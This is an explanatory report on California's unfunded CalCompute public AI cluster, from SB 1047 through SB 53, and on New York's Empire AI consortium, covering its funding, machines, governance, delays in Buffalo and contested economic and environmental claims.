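# State-funded computing for AI research: California's CalCompute and New York's Empire AI

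## Why states took up public AI computing, and California's first attempt in 2024

Through CalCompute and Empire AI, respectively, California and New York have tried to give researchers computing power for artificial intelligence that no technology company controls. Both programs date from 2024. Empire AI, a group of universities and research institutes, had a machine running by October of that year. CalCompute began as a few paragraphs in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The Legislature put CalCompute into law a year later through a different bill, SB 53, but has not provided the money it needs to take effect.

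### What AI research needs computing power for

In AI, "compute" means processing power, counted in chips or arithmetic operations. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to get answers. Researchers need compute for both, but in very different amounts. To learn how a model picks up a dangerous ability, a researcher may have to train several models, changing one ingredient at a time. Testing a finished model for flaws takes mostly inference, and if the model is open-weight (its developer has published the trained parameters), the researcher can run it on a university's own GPUs and study its internal workings.

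Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model, also takes much less computing than the original training. In mid-2024, staff of a California State Assembly committee roughly compared the amounts of data involved. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI reported that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens. A group with few GPUs can therefore do useful research on the behavior of models that others have built, but it cannot build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

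Doing that already cost far more than a university department could afford. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024), Senator Scott Wiener's office put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at more than $100 million. The largest models at the time had probably used about a tenth as many operations.

The gap in hardware was just as wide. A staff analysis of SB 1047, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), quoted a *Washington Post* report from March 2024: Meta planned to acquire 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 for all of its work. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since it sets a whole company's shopping list against one research group's current stock. But no plausible correction closes a gap of that size. Suppose every chip in both counts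 were an H100, Nvidia's leading data-center GPU of the period, running at full rated speed without a break. Meta's chips would get through 10^26 operations in between four and five days. Stanford's 68 would need about 62 years. (Real training runs fall well short of rated speed, so both figures are too low, but the ratio holds.)

Research output had shifted to industry along with the hardware. In 2022 companies produced 32 significant machine learning models and academic researchers produced three, according to Stanford figures in the same *Post* report; in 2014 most breakthroughs still came from universities. Nearly 70 percent of people with AI doctorates were taking jobs in industry, up from 21 percent two decades earlier. This increase suggests that GPUs alone would not restore the universities' position, because salaries were also drawing people away. Scholars who stayed often worked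 with company employees to get computing time, and researchers told the *Post* that this pushed academic work toward commercial uses. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, complained that the public sector was "significantly lagging in resources and talent."

### The federal precedent

In January 2024, a month before California's bill appeared, the federal government began testing its own remedy, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, leads the pilot, which pools computing resources contributed by other organizations. NSF counted 12 federal agencies and 27 outside partners among the contributors, and GovExec (2026) named Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article from Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, listed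 the pool's contents as federal supercomputers, commercial cloud credits, datasets and pre-trained models.

Researchers apply for an allocation of these resources. Granted described the process as a monthly cycle, distinct from a grant competition. Pilot staff then help match each project to a suitable system.

By mid-2026 the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026). California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for CalCompute, puts the pilot's capacity at 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 5,000 H100s, and considers that too little for the country's research needs. The coalition has an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it for the largest jobs. Even at full capacity on a single job, the entire pool would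 take about ten months to perform 10^26 operations. In early 2024, Meta alone planned to buy about 70 times as many chips. For research that starts from an existing model, though, a share of the pool is much more useful than these comparisons suggest.

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but continued. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, to run a permanent operations center. According to Bruch, the award pays for a national portal, user support, training and coordination among the suppliers. The partners still have to supply the chips. A month earlier, NSF had announced a separate $100 million program for state and regional computing hubs, about what Wiener's office had estimated one training run at 10^26 operations would cost. NAIRR also lacks a statute of its own.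 MeriTalk reported in 2026 that a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to establish it in law.

In early 2024, the public alternative to company computing was a two-year trial that relied partly on companies. A state that wanted a more independent alternative would have to own the machines.

### CalCompute enters SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Most of the bill dealt with developers of AI models trained using more than 10^26 operations. They would have to protect their models against theft, be able to shut them down, and test them for hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A section near the end covered CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, which is a bank of linked machines that people use remotely.

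The California Legislature's first version of the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), differed a good deal from the version that reached the governor, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| | Introduced, February 2024 | Final, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | Department of Technology, through hired consultants | A 14-member consortium in the Government Operations Agency |
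| Task | Create the cluster | Write a framework for creating the cluster |
| Report to the Legislature | Every year, with no date for the first | By January 1, 2026 |
| Home of the cluster | None named | University of California, if possible |
| Private donations | Open to the Department of Technology | Open to the University of California, if it becomes the host |
| Start | Only after an appropriation | Only after an appropriation |

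An appropriation is a legislature's authorization to spend a stated sum on a stated purpose. Neither version contained one, or named a sum.

The most important change is in the second row. The February text required a state department to have a cluster built. The August text called for a plan from a committee, including an estimate of what the cluster would cost to build and maintain, possible funding sources, and a process for choosing users and projects. Both texts described the eventual CalCompute as "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with staff to run it and help its users, but the August text no longer required anyone to build it. The change came late in the session. California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, an amended text from the summer, still gave the task to the Department of Technology and its consultants.

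CalCompute's purpose also became broader. In February its "primary focus" was research into the safe and secure deployment of large-scale AI models, alongside equitable innovation. By August the bill required it to make AI in general safe, "ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by supporting research that benefits the public and widening access to computing. Safety researchers could still have used the cluster, but the bill no longer gave their work priority.

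The January 2026 deadline left little time, because the consortium could not start without money and California's next regular budget would not take effect until July 2025. Funding in that budget would have left about six months to appoint 14 people (eight chosen by the Secretary of Government Operations and three each by the leaders of the two legislative chambers), survey the state's computing infrastructure and write the plan.

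### Why a safety bill contained a public cluster

Wiener presented the bill's two halves as parts of one policy. Its opening findings gave the state a role both in avoiding the most severe risks of AI and in making compute accessible to academic researchers and startups. Wiener's office argued that a cluster open to researchers, startups and community groups would help align large AI systems with the needs of Californians. It also promised that these groups could take part in developing such systems, which is hard to reconcile with a price of $100 million per training run and a bill that provided no funding.

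The more concrete argument was about market power, and it came mainly from Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group concerned with concentrated corporate power. The group was one of the bill's three co-sponsors, the term in Sacramento for outside organizations that promote a legislator's bill. It told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and also owned businesses that competed with their customers. To address this, the early bill proposed CalCompute and a rule that cloud companies and frontier developers publish their prices and not discriminate among buyers. The group's announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), put CalCompute in the headline and the safety rules further down. In it, the group's director, Teri Olle, argued that people with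 promising ideas in science or medicine could not get the tools to pursue them.

The other co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, and Encode Justice, a youth-led group. Their published statements focused more on safeguards, although Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund also praised the bill for opening AI innovation to academic researchers and startups.

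CalCompute drew goodwill from groups that disliked or doubted the rest of the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a civil liberties organization, took a "support if amended" position in March, and its letter introduced SB 1047 as a bill to establish a public cluster. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill and dismissed its safety duties as "speculative fiction about imagined threats", but commended the inclusion of CalCompute. These responses show that the cluster was among the least contested parts of the bill, though they don't prove that Wiener added it to win votes.

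The sharpest criticism of the section came from a supporter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The section let the Department of Technology accept private donations. The institute warned the Senate committee that the most likely donors were the large companies the bill would regulate, and that a cluster dependent on their donations could leave the state beholden to them. It asked for limits on donors' influence and a preference for public funds. The final text moved the power to accept donations to the University of California and required the consortium to describe in its report any proposed partnerships or contracts with technology companies, but it did not limit who could give or how much.

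### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed SB 1047 32 to 1 on May 21, 2024. After heavy amendments in August, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9 the next day. These votes were on the whole bill, so they don't measure support for CalCompute alone.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. The objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) all concern regulation. Newsom wrote that rules triggered by a model's size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before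 acting.

Newsom's veto message summarizes SB 1047's duties on developers and on the companies that supply them with computing power, and the new state board that would oversee frontier models, but it does not mention CalCompute. So Newsom neither endorsed nor rejected the idea of a public cluster. CalCompute failed with the rest of the bill because a California governor can strike individual spending items but must otherwise sign or veto a bill whole, and SB 1047 had no spending items.

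Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024) listed "access to public cloud CalCompute" among the things the bill would have provided. This overstates the loss, because if Newsom had signed the bill, California would only have had to write a plan, and not until the Legislature paid for it.

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that leaders in the field would advise the state on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). One of them was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The Senate committee had cited her complaint about the public sector's lack of resources in its case for CalCompute. The Legislature did not try to override the veto by the November 30, 2024 deadline.

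## New York builds Empire AI, 2024 to 2026

When Newsom vetoed the contested SB 1047, New York was less than two weeks from switching on its first Empire AI computer. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed the project in her 2024 State of the State agenda, and the Legislature funded it in the budget that April, so it did not need a separate bill.

### The money, promised and spent

Hochul's first plan called for more than $400 million. The state would provide $250 million for buildings and equipment, the State University of New York (SUNY) $25 million over ten years, and partners more than $125 million, according to Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*. In early 2025 she proposed a second round, which Empire AI put at $165 million, and the Legislature approved the state's share that spring.

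| Source | 2024 plan | Added in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | $250 million | $90 million | $340 million |
| SUNY, over ten years | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| Partners and new members | More than $125 million | $50 million | More than $175 million |
| All sources | More than $400 million | $165 million | More than $565 million |

Officials usually round the total down to "more than $500 million" and describe the state's share as "up to" $340 million, as the Central New York Business Journal reported in 2025.

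Far less money has gone into machines and buildings so far. In June 2025 Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, approved $40 million for the second machine, Beta. The permanent center, Gamma, has a construction budget of $74.5 million (Obando, 2026, *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5M Empire AI New York data center*). *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), by the consultancy HR&A Advisors, put construction and equipment for all three phases at $196 million between 2024 and 2027, about a third of the announced total. Much of the rest is presumably for running costs and later generations of machines. Since Gamma will now open in 2028, the consortium will probably spend some of the $196 million later than HR&A assumed.

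It is less clear where the gift behind the first machine, Alpha, belongs in these totals. The Simons Foundation, a New York charity that funds science, contributed computing power and expert staffing. The state also invested in Alpha, according to *Empire AI comes online, as research begins* (Dinki, 2024).

### Members, board and ownership

The Empire AI consortium began with seven members: SUNY, the City University of New York (CUNY), Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) and the Flatiron Institute, which is part of the Simons Foundation. Three more joined in 2025: Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester. According to Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium*, the $50 million in the second round was to come from these new members, or about $17 million each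 if split evenly.

The members act through Empire AI Consortium Inc., a nonprofit corporation. Officials announced its formation in October 2024. An early fact sheet from Empire AI listed nine directors besides the interim executive director, Robert Harrison. Six came from the founding universities. The others were Tom Secunda of the financial data company Bloomberg, who is also a donor and now chairs the board; Elizabeth Fine, a former counsel to Hochul; and Douglas Grose of NY CREATES, a semiconductor research organization. The Simons Foundation and a state technology office had observers. No cloud company or developer of frontier models had a seat on the board.

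The state paid for most of this, but the nonprofit holds the assets. Empire State Development's $40 million was for the consortium's purchase of Beta's equipment. The nonprofit is also developing the Gamma building, on land under a ground lease that SUNY's trustees approved in December 2025, according to Civic IQ's *SUNY Approves Ground Lease for Empire AI Research Center* (2025).

Empire AI still depends on technology companies as suppliers. Nvidia makes the GPUs in both machines and the software that manages Beta, while VAST Data and DDN supply the storage. A member university must therefore accept Nvidia's prices and delivery dates, but it does not need Nvidia's permission to start a project.

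### How a researcher gets time

Only faculty at the nine member universities and the research groups they lead can apply to use Empire AI. The startups and community groups that Wiener's office hoped to serve in California would not qualify.

The procedure differs by campus. In *Empire AI* (2025), a call for proposals open from August 1 to September 17, the University of Rochester asked applicants to show how they would use the machines and what the science might yield. It expected teams to have substantial computing experience and preferred that they test the work on a campus cluster first. A committee appointed by the vice president for research would choose the projects, giving priority to those with outside funding or a plan to get it. That priority helps the consortium recover its costs but disadvantages researchers with an unfashionable question and no grant.

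Successful applicants receive "service units". According to Columbia University's *Empire AI*, an hour on one Alpha GPU uses one unit and an hour on one Beta GPU uses two. Storage also uses units. The two machines are supposed to deliver 6.3 million units a year, with 700,000 for each institution, which works out to nine equal shares. One share can run 40 Beta GPUs around the clock. If the shares are equal, SUNY's 64 campuses together receive the same amount as RPI.

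A Beta GPU costs $1 an hour, or two units at 50 cents each, and Columbia pays half of that for its own researchers. A new Columbia project can ask for up to 2,000 units, enough to run eight Beta GPUs for about five days, and the project pays $500. Researchers can request more during the year, and the university decides case by case. They can pay double to use a priority queue. Those who run out of units can still submit jobs to a free queue, but the system may interrupt those jobs to make room for others.

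These charges are recent. Mount Sinai's *New York State's Empire AI*, a guide for its researchers, said that use was free and that charging would start in March 2026. Even if members bought every unit, the consortium would collect only about $3.2 million a year, too little to buy new machines on Beta's scale very often.

Mount Sinai has barred its staff from putting patient data on Empire AI, even with identifying details removed, because the system lacked the necessary security and regulatory framework. Columbia expects part of Beta to meet the requirements for sensitive data by late 2026 or early 2027. Until then, hospitals need their own machines. Mount Sinai's cluster, Minerva, had more H100s than Empire AI when the guide appeared.

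### Alpha and Beta

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | October 2024 | Fully online August 2026 | Late summer 2028 (expected) |
| Hardware | 96 H100s at first; 192 GPUs after a 2025 upgrade | 288 B200s | At least five times Alpha and Beta (HR&A's expectation) |
| Cost | Simons Foundation gift plus state money | $40 million | $74.5 million for construction |
| Site | University at Buffalo, downtown | University at Buffalo, downtown | New 46,000-square-foot building, North Campus |

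Alpha opened in an existing university computing center, 18 months ahead of schedule. Empire AI's fact sheet lists 96 GPUs, while Columbia counts 104 in the original machine. Alpha ranked 243rd that November on the TOP500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and it was running at full capacity by early 2025.

Beta took longer. Empire AI announced Beta's "launch" in mid-2025, just after the state approved the money. Rochester told its faculty to expect the machine in December 2025, RPI's *Empire AI* gave April 2026, and Columbia gave the end of May. Beta was fully online in August, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). Rochester's allocations were to run from December 2025 through November 2026, so less than four months of that period remained when Beta became fully available.

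Hochul's office says Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training, 40 times for inference and eight times for storage. Beta has three times as many GPUs as the original Alpha, so the training figure would require each GPU to train models nearly four times as fast. In its call, Rochester promised smaller gains, up to about seven times the training speed and 20 times the inference speed. The consortium counts one Beta hour as two Alpha hours, which would make Beta's capacity six times the original Alpha's and three times the upgraded Alpha's. This exchange rate determines how much work a researcher can do with an allocation, though it doesn't directly measure speed.

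Hochul calls Beta the most powerful academic research computer in the country; a year earlier, the consortium had called it "one of the most powerful". It is still small by company standards. Even at 11 times Alpha's capacity and running nonstop at full rated speed, Beta would need about three years to reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. By August 2026, more than 300 projects had queued for the machine, more than one per GPU.

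### The delays to Gamma

In October 2024 Hochul hoped to have the permanent center built within 18 months to two years, or by October 2026 at the latest. In mid-2025 the consortium still described it as on schedule for 2026. By December 2025, HR&A expected it to be finished in 2027. In August 2026 Hochul's office gave the end of 2027 as the completion date and said that construction "continues", although officials did not break ground until November 19. University at Buffalo's *Officials break ground on Empire AI’s permanent home at UB* (2026) then said that Gamma would start operating in late summer 2028.

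Part of the last change may reflect different definitions of completion, since a building can be finished months before its computers work. Columbia's timeline had the building opening in mid-to-late 2027 and the full system running in the first half of 2028. But this gap cannot explain most of a two-year delay.

The university announced the new date without giving a reason. Hochul's executive order of July 2026 paused some state permits for very large new data centers, but it is unlikely to be the reason for the change because it exempted research facilities, including Empire AI.

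The record points instead to slow preparation. The consortium was already receiving bids for the center in October 2024, but SUNY's trustees did not approve the ground lease until 14 months later. Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026) reports that the project was still looking for local contractors in October 2026. The project also grew. Columbia dates Gamma's conceptual design to January 2025, shortly before the plan for three more members and another $165 million became public. The expansion could easily have forced the planners to rework the design, though this is a guess from the order of events.

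The consortium put Alpha and Beta in existing buildings, so researchers could start work before Gamma opens. But if Gamma opens on the new date, Alpha's oldest GPUs will have been running for almost four years.

### What researchers have used the machines for

HR&A counted 139 projects on Alpha by November 2025, involving more than 500 researchers. It classed 52 of the projects as technology and digital media, 47 as biotechnology and life sciences, and 40 as advanced manufacturing and clean technology. These industry categories suit an economic study better than a scientific one, because a project on the reliability of language models and one on video games could both count as technology and digital media.

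Columbia had 34 projects and Cornell 27, together 44 percent of the total. SUNY had 22 and CUNY 11, so the two public systems accounted for less than a quarter of the projects, though the program relies mainly on state money. The count measures projects, not GPU hours, and it predates Beta and the charges. Still, formal access does not seem to have been enough to bring in public university researchers in proportion to their numbers. Columbia and Cornell may have had more people experienced in using supercomputers.

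At Binghamton University, part of SUNY, Jeremy Blackburn used Alpha to analyze millions of social media posts for a study of online hate. Empire AI said this would take 10 to 15 weeks on Alpha, compared with more than 20 years on the lab's own equipment. At RPI, Ge Wang was building models to help analyze CT scans for lung cancer, and Tian Zheng of Columbia was modeling the climate to help communities prepare for extreme weather. Since Beta opened, University at Buffalo researchers have worked on tools for brain and gastrointestinal surgery, sustainable farming and financial market data, according to the university's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026).

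The consortium and the state have presented these projects mostly by their aims and the time saved, rather than by published results. Blackburn's speedup of 70-fold or more, for example, shows how little computing the lab had before, but not whether the analysis found anything new about online hate. The consortium asks users to cite a 2025 article about Empire AI by Stacie Bloom and colleagues so that it can track the resulting papers automatically. A list of those papers, with the GPU hours used for each, would give the Legislature better evidence than the number of projects does.

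### The economic impact study

The largest claims for Empire AI's benefits come from HR&A's December 2025 study. Empire AI publicized the study as a "new independent analysis", although Friends of Empire AI, a group of supporters, had commissioned it.

HR&A projected that Empire AI could raise the productivity of research and development in New York by $266 million a year, or more than $2.7 billion over ten years. It called this a return of more than five to one, which implies a cost of about $500 million. HR&A assumed that important industries would adopt the new tools and techniques, and that Empire AI could help researchers more than double their productivity. These are large assumptions about a program whose first machine had been running for just over a year. HR&A also presented ten case studies, but it chose them partly for their potential economic and social benefits, so they cannot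 show how a typical project turns out.

The estimates for construction and equipment are more reliable because they start from a spending plan. Of the $196 million, HR&A expected $90 million to go to suppliers and contractors in New York, generating $155 million in economic output and nearly 200 jobs a year from 2024 to 2027. More than half of the money would therefore leave the state. The $155 million is also gross output, and the state could have produced jobs and output by building something else with the same money, so this part of the study gives little reason to prefer a supercomputer.

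### Power, water and cost in Buffalo

In February 2026 opponents of the center started a petition, *No AI data center at UB North*, which has drawn about 350 signatures. They asked for soil and environmental testing before construction and raised concerns about water, electricity, utility bills and other uses for the money. They put the cost at $1.5 billion, about 20 times Gamma's construction budget and well above Empire AI's total announced funding. The University at Buffalo does plan nearly $2 billion of construction over the next decade, but Empire AI is only one of the projects (Hill, 2026, *UB moves to decarbonize North Campus*).

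The university says that Gamma will mostly use outside air to remove heat and will need its water-cooling system only in the hottest months. The center will draw up to 5 megawatts of electricity at first, but its design allows for 15. At a constant 15 megawatts, it would use about 130 million kilowatt-hours a year.

The source of that electricity is less clear than Empire AI's publicity suggested. An earlier version of Empire AI's *Who We Are* said the center would run on "clean, renewable hydropower from Niagara Falls". But in July 2025 the New York Power Authority, which owns the Niagara hydroelectric plant, approved 15 megawatts that it would buy for Empire AI on the energy market, according to NYPA (2025). Power from the market comes from a mix of plants, unless the authority makes a specific deal with a renewable supplier. A later version of *Who We Are* leaves out the hydropower claim,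 but Columbia was still repeating it in November 2026.

The university's main environmental argument is that it will reuse Gamma's heat. Empire AI (2026) described a plan to connect Gamma to the campus's central cooling plant through two 30-inch water pipes. New heat pumps at the plant would help warm buildings across the North Campus, many of which now rely on inefficient electric heating.

That could use energy the computers would otherwise waste, but the state is providing $62 million for this phase of the campus energy plan, on top of Empire AI's own funding. This is nearly as much as the construction budget for Gamma. Laura Hubbard, the university's vice president for finance and administration, argues that "the cost of doing nothing is not zero", because much of the campus's heating and cooling equipment is about 60 years old and nearing the end of its useful life.

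## CalCompute in law but without money, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, while researchers were filling Empire AI's first machine with work, Scott Wiener brought CalCompute back to the California Legislature. He introduced SB 53 on January 7. By February 27, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covered only CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. This time, the safety rules for developers of frontier models came later. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

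The law's rules for developers took effect in 2026, but its CalCompute section has a separate condition that the state does not appear to have met.

### What section 11546.8 requires

SB 53 put CalCompute into section 11546.8 of the Government Code. The text, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, is close to the final SB 1047 version, but its deadline is a year later. The section creates a consortium inside the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's purchasing, technology and personnel departments. As in SB 1047, the consortium would only write a framework for the cluster, and the section does not require anyone to build it.

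The section also keeps SB 1047's purposes (research that benefits the public and wider access to computing) and its required parts (a fully owned and hosted cloud platform, and staff to run it and help its users). The ownership requirement would probably rule out a program that mostly hands out credits for commercial clouds, which are part of what the NAIRR pilot offers. But the section doesn't specify who must own the platform. A cluster owned by the University of California (UC) would clearly qualify, and one owned by a nonprofit, as in New York, presumably would too.

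The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute at UC "to the extent possible", so it can choose another host if UC refuses or asks too much.

The consortium would have 14 unpaid members:

| Seats | Who fills them | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | UC, other universities and research institutions, and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
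| 3 | Labor organizations whose workers AI affects | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

The secretary, whom the governor appoints, would therefore fill a majority of the seats. The section does not reserve a seat for a safety researcher or a startup, and it does not bar AI company employees from the expert seats.

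The consortium's report to the Legislature, due by January 1, 2027, must contain seven elements. Four form the core of a plan: a survey of California's existing public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure, the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute with possible sources of money, a governance structure, and rules for use, including how to choose users and projects. Two more concern workers: an analysis of the state's technology workforce and recommendations for how CalCompute could give priority to current public employees. The seventh must describe any proposed deal with a technology company or other outside organization and show that it is consistent with the ownership and staffing requirements and the preference for UC. Labor also has three seats on the consortium, whereas the CalCompute provisions mention safety only as one of four qualities that CalCompute should promote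 in AI.

The consortium dissolves once the agency submits the report. No public body would then have a duty to carry out the plan, so the Legislature would need to act again to get a cluster built, unless UC chose to build one with its own money. If UC became the host, it could accept private donations for CalCompute without limit, as under SB 1047.

### The condition in subdivision (k)

Under subdivision (k), the CalCompute section of SB 53 takes effect only once lawmakers appropriate money for its purposes, through "a budget act, or other measure". SB 53 did not appropriate the money itself. The official summary printed with the signed text lists "Appropriation: NO".

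The condition covers the whole section, including the sentence that creates the consortium. Until the Legislature provides money, there are no seats for the secretary or the legislative leaders to fill. The January 2027 deadline isn't in force either, so the agency won't break the law by missing it. The state's online register of required reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still listed the framework as due on that date and showed no filing as of August 2026.

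If the Legislature included CalCompute in the 2027-28 budget, which starts in July 2027, the section would become operative with its required report already six months overdue, unless lawmakers also changed the deadline.

The funding condition sets no minimum, so the Legislature can start the process by paying for the plan alone, without funding a cluster. Because consortium members receive only their expenses, the plan would mostly need a small staff and perhaps some consultants. But lawmakers have to spend money before the consortium can tell them how much the full project would cost, which makes CalCompute hard to sell to a budget committee.

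New York did this in the opposite order: it committed the money first, and the universities worked out many of the details afterward.

The words "or other measure" allow the money to come from outside the annual budget, in principle from a bond act. But the $7.5 billion research bond signed in September 2026 would activate section 11546.8 only if lawmakers appropriated some of the proceeds for the section's purposes. A grant that let a university laboratory buy GPUs would add to California's public computing but would not create the CalCompute consortium.

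### Two budgets

The 2025-26 budget was unlikely to fund CalCompute because lawmakers adopted it in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. They could have added money later in the fiscal year, but as of May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, the private group behind California Compute, was still telling potential applicants that no one had been appointed and that appointments required an appropriation.

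The 2026-27 budget was the first real opportunity to fund CalCompute. On April 28, 2026, an Assembly subcommittee took up requests from the Government Operations Agency and its departments, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Agenda* (2026). The agency did not ask for anything for CalCompute. It requested $4 million a year to revive a program for better college teaching, about $3.6 million and ten positions for a new civil rights office, and authority for four positions to staff a career education council.

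In the same agenda, the Department of Technology made a request under SB 53 for one permanent manager and $360,000 in one-time money for temporary help or consultants. It said these would help it meet statutory deadlines and deliver "commonsense guardrails" for AI. Section 11546.8, the CalCompute section, gives the department no role, so the request was almost certainly for its other work under the law. Subdivision (k) calls for an appropriation specifically for that section's purposes, so general SB 53 funding would not satisfy it.

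The governor revises the proposed budget every May. Daniel Romo, who directs the private group, said this revision left out CalCompute, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). Given the April agenda, the administration probably never included CalCompute, rather than cutting an existing item.

Legislative leaders and Newsom announced a final agreement on June 26. The overview in the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists dozens of spending decisions, some as small as a few million dollars, and CalCompute is not among them. Its absence makes a large appropriation very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because an overview could easily leave out a few hundred thousand dollars for a planning committee.

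The California Legislature's *AB113* (2026) changed many items in the budget after it passed. The best evidence that it added no money for CalCompute comes from later in the year. In November the Government Operations Agency was still recommending that the state establish CalCompute and was proposing a new way to pay for it. On December 1 StateScoop reported that the private group had stepped in because the budget left the initiative out. Both would be hard to explain if the agency had received planning money over the summer. So it is very likely that neither budget funded CalCompute, and that the state has appointed no members and received no official report.

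### What the money would have bought

Section 11546.8 includes no cost figure and leaves the estimate to the consortium. New York's spending gives a rough idea of the scale. Beta's equipment and Gamma's building together come to about $115 million, or about 0.03 percent of the $351.7 billion in state spending that the Assembly committee reported for 2026-27. Electricity, staff and replacement chips would add to that every year.

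California could have afforded a modest cluster, then, but it was a bad year for a new program without powerful supporters. Lawmakers were trying to shrink a long-term deficit while delaying or softening cuts to health care for low-income residents. They did set aside smaller sums for using commercial AI. StateScoop reported $560,000 to help procurement staff with generative AI purchases and modernization. In June, Newsom also announced a contract that lets state agencies use Anthropic's Claude at half price. Buying access to a finished model is cheaper than building a cluster, and agencies can use it right away.

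### The private group and its report

A report on CalCompute may still appear by January 1, 2027, though not the one the law describes. The UC CalCompute Coalition has organized the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, which includes researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford and the University of Southern California, and participants from other organizations, including Empire AI.

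The shared name has already caused confusion. StateScoop introduced the report as the work of the state's own initiative, although later in the same article Romo described "an independent community group" that had been working with the Government Operations Agency and decided to form a consortium itself. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," Romo said.

That approval does not make the group the CalCompute consortium. The Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee did not choose its members, so it lacks the guaranteed places for labor and public interest groups. Its report cannot fulfill the agency's duty to the Legislature, and the group won't have to dissolve afterward. Earlier in 2026, the coalition had planned to nominate members to the official body. It was collecting applications from people who wanted seats and lobbying for the appropriation that would create those seats.

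The private report could still be useful. Romo said it would show which agencies, institutions, cities and communities have computing capacity, who lacks it, and how the owners could share it. It will also cover worker training programs. These topics closely match the first element of the official report and partly match the workforce element. The coalition says it is researching all seven elements, but Romo's description to StateScoop did not include a cost estimate or a governance plan, which a budget committee would need most. Romo also wants to keep the map of computing resources up to date after January, which the law does not require of the official consortium.

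Because the group exists to get CalCompute built, its inventory of machines will be more reliable than its conclusions about how many more California needs. If the Legislature eventually funds the official consortium, the inventory could save the consortium several months.

### A surcharge on safety reviews

The agency's own proposal came out of an unrelated assignment. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The four topics listed in the order included a "kill switch" for frontier models and outside reviewers stationed inside AI companies, but not public computing.

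The agency nonetheless called for CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource, StateScoop reported, and suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations. These are private bodies that will assess AI models for safety under a framework that Newsom signed into law in September 2026. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), put four other recommendations at the top, including emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors.

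A surcharge is attractive when the budget is tight because it would not draw on general tax revenue. Unlike a donor, a company paying a surcharge could not threaten to withdraw its contribution if it disliked a research project.

But the money would be slow to arrive and hard to predict. Newsom's order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria that verification organizations must meet, and those organizations cannot charge for certified reviews until the state certifies them. A 10 percent surcharge would cover equipment like Beta's only if developers spent $400 million on reviews. The revenue would also depend on whether developers have to buy reviews. The November recommendations would make independent testing mandatory, so CalCompute's funding would be much safer if the Legislature adopted that proposal too.

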